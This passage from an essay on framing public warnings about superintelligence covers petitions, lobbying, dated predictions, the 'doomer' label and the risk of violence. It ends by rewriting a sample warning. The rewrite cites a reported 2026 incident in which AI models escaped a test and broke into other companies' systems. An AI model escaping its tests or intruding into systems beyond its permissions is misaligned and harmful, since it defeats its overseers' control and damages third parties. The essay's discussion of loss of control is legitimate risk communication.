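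*Protect people not Big Tech's profits*, a petition started in August on Change.org (2026), is also about control. It asks people to support a declaration whose first two principles are "Keep Humans in Charge" and "No Concentration of Power". Like Kulveit's phrase, this message lets people object to superintelligence without having to picture extinction.

Private conversations allow more detail and don't have to persuade the average voter. Soares says frank talks in Washington have often gone well. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Their support may encourage other politicians who were afraid of sounding foolish to do the same.

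But outsiders can't correct what an official hears in a private meeting. Altman's reported 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", for example, needed more scrutiny. Anyone who warns officials privately should say that the builder could lose control at least as clearly as they say that AI will be powerful. Soares also admits that the officials who agree with him can't solve the problem unless far more officials get involved, in the United States and elsewhere. Most private campaigns will therefore need a public campaign at some point.

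### What warnings can cost

A warning that gives a date can be publicly proved wrong. In September 2026, Coxon issued a warning about the period up to the end of the decade, and Amodei issued one about the next 6 to 12 months. Both said "could" or "might", but people tend to remember the date and forget the qualification. If those dates pass and the predicted events haven't happened, opponents will quote the warnings to discredit later ones, including better ones.

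Leaving out the date also has a drawback. Social Change Lab found that people were more willing to act on harms that were happening now than on later ones, and Soares's case for plain speaking depends partly on time being short. One solution is to tie the warning to an event instead of a year. A phrase such as "before AI does most AI research" is still urgent but doesn't go out of date on a particular day.

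Warnings of extinction may also leave people feeling hopeless. The founder argues in the post that people need somebody to rescue and a part to play, and extinction seems to offer neither. The truck driver in the AP-NORC poll similarly said he couldn't do anything to control AI. A demand for an international halt at least gives people something to support, but it may make them feel more helpless if they think governments will never agree to it.

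The word "doomer" lets opponents dismiss a person without answering the person's argument. Kulveit worried that alarmed people would reward one another for high estimates of the danger, and a group that seems to compete over how worried it is will have trouble losing the label. In the focus groups, conservatives who heard only that famous executives were worried tended to regard the future dangers as fearmongering. An incident that anyone could check was harder to dismiss. Partisanship could do more lasting damage than the label. If one party adopts the warning as its own, supporters of the other may reject it for that reason, and a slowdown that lasts through several elections needs support from both parties.

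Warnings can also frighten or enrage somebody dangerous. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) described two attacks on Sam Altman that April as worrying signs that opposition to AI could become violent. The attacks don't by themselves show that warnings of extinction incited anyone, since people have many reasons to be angry with AI companies. If the danger from AI is real, the possibility of violence isn't a good reason to conceal it.

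The risk of violence is a good reason to be careful about whom a message blames and what it says people can do. A message that says a few named executives are about to kill everyone, and that nothing lawful will stop them, could lead an unstable reader to consider violence. Violence would be wrong. It would also fail to stop a race with many competitors, because the other companies would carry on, and it would give governments a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as a threat. The message is safer if it explains what voters, employees and governments can do, which also fits the research on fear appeals.

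### One warning, rewritten

The following sample warning is invented, but it combines claims that often appear together:

> Superintelligence could arrive by 2028. Whoever builds it first will control the most powerful technology in history. If they get it wrong, it could kill us all.

Its middle sentence is an advertisement for racing. The last one suggests that the danger comes from builders who make mistakes, and most builders will assume that they won't. It also asks for nothing. A version that avoids these problems might read:

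> Nobody has a proven way to control an AI far more capable than people. A company or country that built one today would probably lose control of it, as would everyone else, so building it first would not be a victory. In 2026, much weaker models from OpenAI escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems. You can ask your representative to support independent inspections, the power to stop unsafe training, and an agreement that holds other countries to the same rules.

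The rewritten warning describes the builder as facing the same danger as everyone else and gives no date. It uses a real incident to make the danger easier to believe, and it asks for one simple act. It includes the inspections and the agreement to persuade readers who would accept a slowdown if they trusted their rivals to keep to it.

These changes are inferred from the game models, the message tests and the research on fear. Nobody has tested this wording, and it may not work. It is longer and duller than the original, so fewer people may repeat it. It still has to say that the AI would be far more capable than people, and some readers will want such an AI whatever the rest of the message says. A developer who expects to solve the control problem in time could agree with the whole message and keep building.

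A useful test would be to show the two versions to engineers, investors and officials as well as voters, and ask them how dangerous they think superintelligence is and how much their own side would gain by building it first. The rewritten version would fail at its main purpose if it raised their estimate of that gain as much as their estimate of the danger.
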